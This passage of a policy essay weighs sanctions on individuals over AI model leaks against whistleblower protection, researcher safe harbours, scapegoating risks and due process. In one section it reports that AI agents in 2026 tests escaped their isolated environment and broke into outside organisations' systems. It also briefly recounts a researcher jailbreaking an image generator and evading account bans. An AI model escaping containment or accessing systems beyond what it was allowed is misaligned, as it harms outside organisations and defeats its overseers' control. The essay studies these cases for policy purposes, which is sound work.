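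California's SB 53 partly fills that gap. A U.S. Senate bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would go further. Senators from both parties introduced it in May 2025, and its sponsor Chuck Grassley tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026. It was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

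| | SB 53 (in force) | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can report a danger | Employees whose work concerns the risk of serious safety incidents | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of federal law involving AI, a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger, or a security lapse that could let someone steal a leading model |
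| Whom they can tell | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate | A regulator, law enforcement, Congress, a manager, or a colleague with power to act |
| What they can win after retaliation | Damages and a court order against the employer | Their job back, double back pay and damages |
| Are they protected if they go to the press? | Not expressly | Not expressly |

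Under SB 53, once an employee shows in court that her report contributed to her dismissal, the developer must provide "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway, according to the text published by FindLaw. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company, and must tell them every month what has happened to their report.

The law has large gaps, though. A danger counts as a catastrophic risk only if it could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* warns that an employee may have no way to tell whether a danger is that large. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, which is trivial for a large developer, though a lawsuit could cost it more. An amendment also removed protection for contractors, according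 to a California Assembly analysis. Contractors do a lot of safety testing, so they may well be the first to see a danger.

Federal trade-secret law already has a narrower exception. It protects people from prosecution and lawsuits for giving a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so solely to report a suspected crime or other breach of law. It would not help someone reporting a danger that broke no law.

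A new rule against leaks could protect anyone who reports a danger to specified officials, while still punishing anyone who publishes the weights. An employee can describe alarming test results without handing over the model, and officials can check the results by running their own tests on the developer's computers. The exception should be part of the leak rule itself, because the federal bill protects only a "lawful act", and a new law that banned the disclosure might remove that protection.

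A thief could misuse this exception by sending one file to a regulator and the rest to a rival company. But the exception would cover only the first file, so it would not weaken deterrence much. The more serious harm is to honest employees whom officials ignore, because they could still face a penalty if they then gave confidential test results to a newspaper.

### Lost safety research

Outside researchers often find a model's flaws by making it do something its developer's terms forbid. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, counted 127 different restrictions in the policies of 30 developers, and found that developers rarely explain how they enforce them. A researcher may therefore not know which experiment will lead a developer to close their account.

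Reid Southen, a film artist, got the image generator Midjourney to produce near-copies of film stills, and the company banned him. He opened two more accounts to finish his investigation, and the company banned those too. Jailbreaking alone is not unauthorised access, but returning with a new account after a ban probably is. A strict personal sanction for unauthorised access could therefore have punished someone who was documenting a flaw.

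Southen co-wrote the paper that introduced the idea of a safe harbour for AI testers. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers promise researchers both a legal and a technical safe harbour. The legal one would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits if they followed agreed rules for reporting flaws, and the technical one would protect their accounts from suspension. Developers could let universities or non-profits decide who qualified, or give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal.

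Longpre et al. report that fear of losing access leads researchers to delay work, share results only with close contacts, or study less sensitive flaws. Their evidence comes from informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, who wanted to be protected from losing access, so it doesn't show how much research the field has lost.

Since then, developers have adopted parts of the proposal. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several others have signed the EU's voluntary code for AI developers. Signatories to its safety chapter promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who test their models and publish the results. The promise applies only if the evaluators do not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data or endanger the public, and if they follow the developer's procedure for disclosing flaws. In January 2026 HackerOne, which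 runs reward schemes for finding security flaws, published a standard safe-harbour promise that any AI company can adopt.

These protections mostly help people whom a developer recognises as evaluators. A stranger who tests a model without asking may still lose their account, and no leading developer is known to promise otherwise. Developers have reason to be cautious, because an attacker could claim to be a researcher. If a university vouched for each tester, false claims would be harder to make, but independent researchers like Southen would first have to find a sponsor.

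One of the few measurements of how tighter security affects research comes from biology. *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) compares publications on anthrax and Ebola before and after these laws restricted who may handle dangerous pathogens. The number of papers and authors grew after 2002, and more institutions worked together, although many scientists had feared that the laws would drive people away.

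But each million dollars of American funding produced far fewer papers than before, which the researchers describe as a two- to fivefold increase in the cost of research. Authors also left the field more quickly, which did not happen among scientists studying *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the laws did not restrict.

The laws may not have caused all of this. Funding rose rapidly after the 2001 anthrax letters, and a field that suddenly receives a lot of money may spend it less efficiently. The study also can't separate the effect of the threat of prison from the effects of guards, inspections and paperwork. It suggests that strict access rules for AI would not end safety research as long as somebody paid for the extra work, but AI safety researchers might not get the kind of funding that biologists received.

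### Scapegoats

After a security failure, a company may want to blame one employee, because that suggests the rest of its system was sound. In 2017 hackers stole the personal data of more than 140 million people from the credit agency Equifax, which had not fixed a known software flaw. Its former chief executive told Congress that an individual had failed to pass on a warning about the flaw. *The Equifax Data Breach* (House Oversight Committee, 2018) found that the company had dismissed a senior manager the day before this testimony for not forwarding an email, although nobody had told him to forward it. Equifax had also left a security certificate expired for 19 months, so it could not properly inspect traffic on the affected system.

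The same could easily happen after an AI leak. A company might name the contractor who lent out her login but say little about why that login was enough to access a restricted model. Personal sanctions would make this more tempting, since an official finding against the contractor would seem to settle who was at fault.

People have set up tests in which AI models broke into outside systems, though no person is known to have decided on a break-in. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part (Slabe, 2026, *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*). Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity tests and found six in which Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. It mainly blamed a misconfiguration that left the test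 machines connected to the internet (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*). In the most serious incident, the fictional company that the model was supposed to attack had the same name as a real one.

Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, calls this a "responsibility gap". Criminal law usually requires a guilty mind, which an AI agent doesn't have in law, and the people around it may not have foreseen what it would do. Punishing the engineer who configured the network would fill the gap by blaming the person closest to the mistake, but it would leave out the managers who decided how much checking such a test needed.

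Slabe would make the company criminally liable instead. A company would commit an offence if an AI system it developed and deployed, even internally, caused harm above a set threshold. It could avoid conviction by proving it had taken reasonable precautions. The idea comes from a British law under which large organisations are guilty if they fail to prevent certain frauds. A court could order a convicted company to withdraw a model or improve its safeguards, which a fine on an engineer would not achieve.

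This approach fits the agent incidents well, because the company controls the precautions and has the records. But it could discourage companies from looking for incidents, a problem Arlen identified with corporate liability in general. Anthropic found its incidents by searching its own tests, and it might have searched less eagerly if each discovery could have led to prosecution. Slabe's offence would therefore also need a reduced penalty for prompt reporting.

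### Error and excess

Even good monitoring can flag many innocent people when the offence is rare. Suppose 5,000 people can copy a model's weights and one of them steals a copy this year. The company's software has a 90% chance of flagging the thief, but it also flags one in 200 of the others. It will flag about 25 innocent people, so a flagged person has less than a 4% chance of being the thief. These numbers are invented, but they show why an alert should start an investigation and not put somebody on a list.

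Investigators may also concentrate on the wrong group. In 2018 the US Justice Department started the China Initiative to fight economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for China's benefit. *The US crackdown on Chinese economic espionage is a mess* (Guo, Aloe and Hao, 2021) examined 77 cases and found that nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. Only about a quarter had been convicted by then, though some cases were still open. Many cases against academics concerned failure to disclose links with China rather than spying. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineering professor at MIT, in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later.

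The US Justice Department ended the China Initiative in February 2022. The official who reviewed it said he had seen no sign that prosecutors acted out of prejudice, but accepted that the programme had created a harmful perception of bias. A high share of Chinese defendants doesn't by itself prove bias, since the programme targeted theft for China. The weak cases against academics are more troubling, because prosecutors publicly accused them and then could not sustain the charges.

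The initiative also frightened people nobody had accused. *Caught in the crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities and found that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Worried scientists may have been more likely to answer, so the true shares could be lower. AI laboratories employ many people born in China, and sanctions that seemed to target them could drive skilled researchers to take their knowledge to Chinese companies.

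Lifelong bars can be excessive. A 24-year-old contractor who lends a friend her login might be no danger at 40, and a permanent bar would give her no reason to help investigators or to reform. A lifelong bar is much easier to justify for someone who sold a model's weights. Even then, it may be enough to bar that person for life from access to weights, rather than from all AI work.

### Safeguards and their costs

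Requiring intent would protect people who make honest mistakes. An authority could bar someone only if they knew they were not allowed to use or share the model. Careless people might have to retrain or lose some access, but they would not be barred. But some guilty people would escape, as Linwei Ding did on the espionage charges when prosecutors couldn't prove his intent. Developers could make knowledge easier to prove by showing a clear warning at each login and before anyone copied weights.

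An accused person should also get notice of the evidence and a hearing before a bar takes effect. This takes time, and contested FDA cases have lasted for years. Warning someone who may still have a copy of the weights is also risky, since they could publish it or leave the country. A developer could suspend access immediately, and a court could order the person to hand over any copies before hearing their side. The court would then hear them within, say, two weeks, and the suspension would end if nobody brought a case within 60 days.

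Until the hearing, only the companies that need to block the accused person's access should know the accused person's name. Publicity causes much of the damage to a career, and clearing someone afterwards can't undo that damage. Secrecy would reduce deterrence a little, because other employees would hear about the case later, and a company outside the arrangement might hire the person in the meantime.

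Fixed-term bans would suit most offences, and people would know the penalty in advance. For example, someone who shares a login for the first time might lose vetted access for six months, while someone who deliberately passes on weights might be banned from handling them for ten years. Some offenders would offend again after their bans ended, so anyone returning from a ban should have to apply afresh for the most sensitive access. If Nagin's findings about long prison sentences also hold for bans, replacing a lifelong ban with a ten-year one would reduce deterrence only slightly.

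Anyone barred should be able to appeal to people who work for neither the developer nor the agency that brought the case. An innocent person could lose years of work if the bar stayed in force during the appeal, as the nuclear engineer David Geisen did, but lifting it could let a guilty person regain access to model weights. A sensible compromise would keep the person away from restricted models but let them do other AI work until the appeal ended. The appeal body could also publish figures on the nationality of the people accused and cleared, so that a pattern like the China Initiative's would be noticed sooner.

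Finally, whenever an authority considers a sanction on an employee, it should also examine the employer's security and the managers responsible for it. The audits in the proposed FRONTIER Act would help with this. Investigating both the employee and the employer would take longer and cost more, and might tempt the employer to hide the leak.
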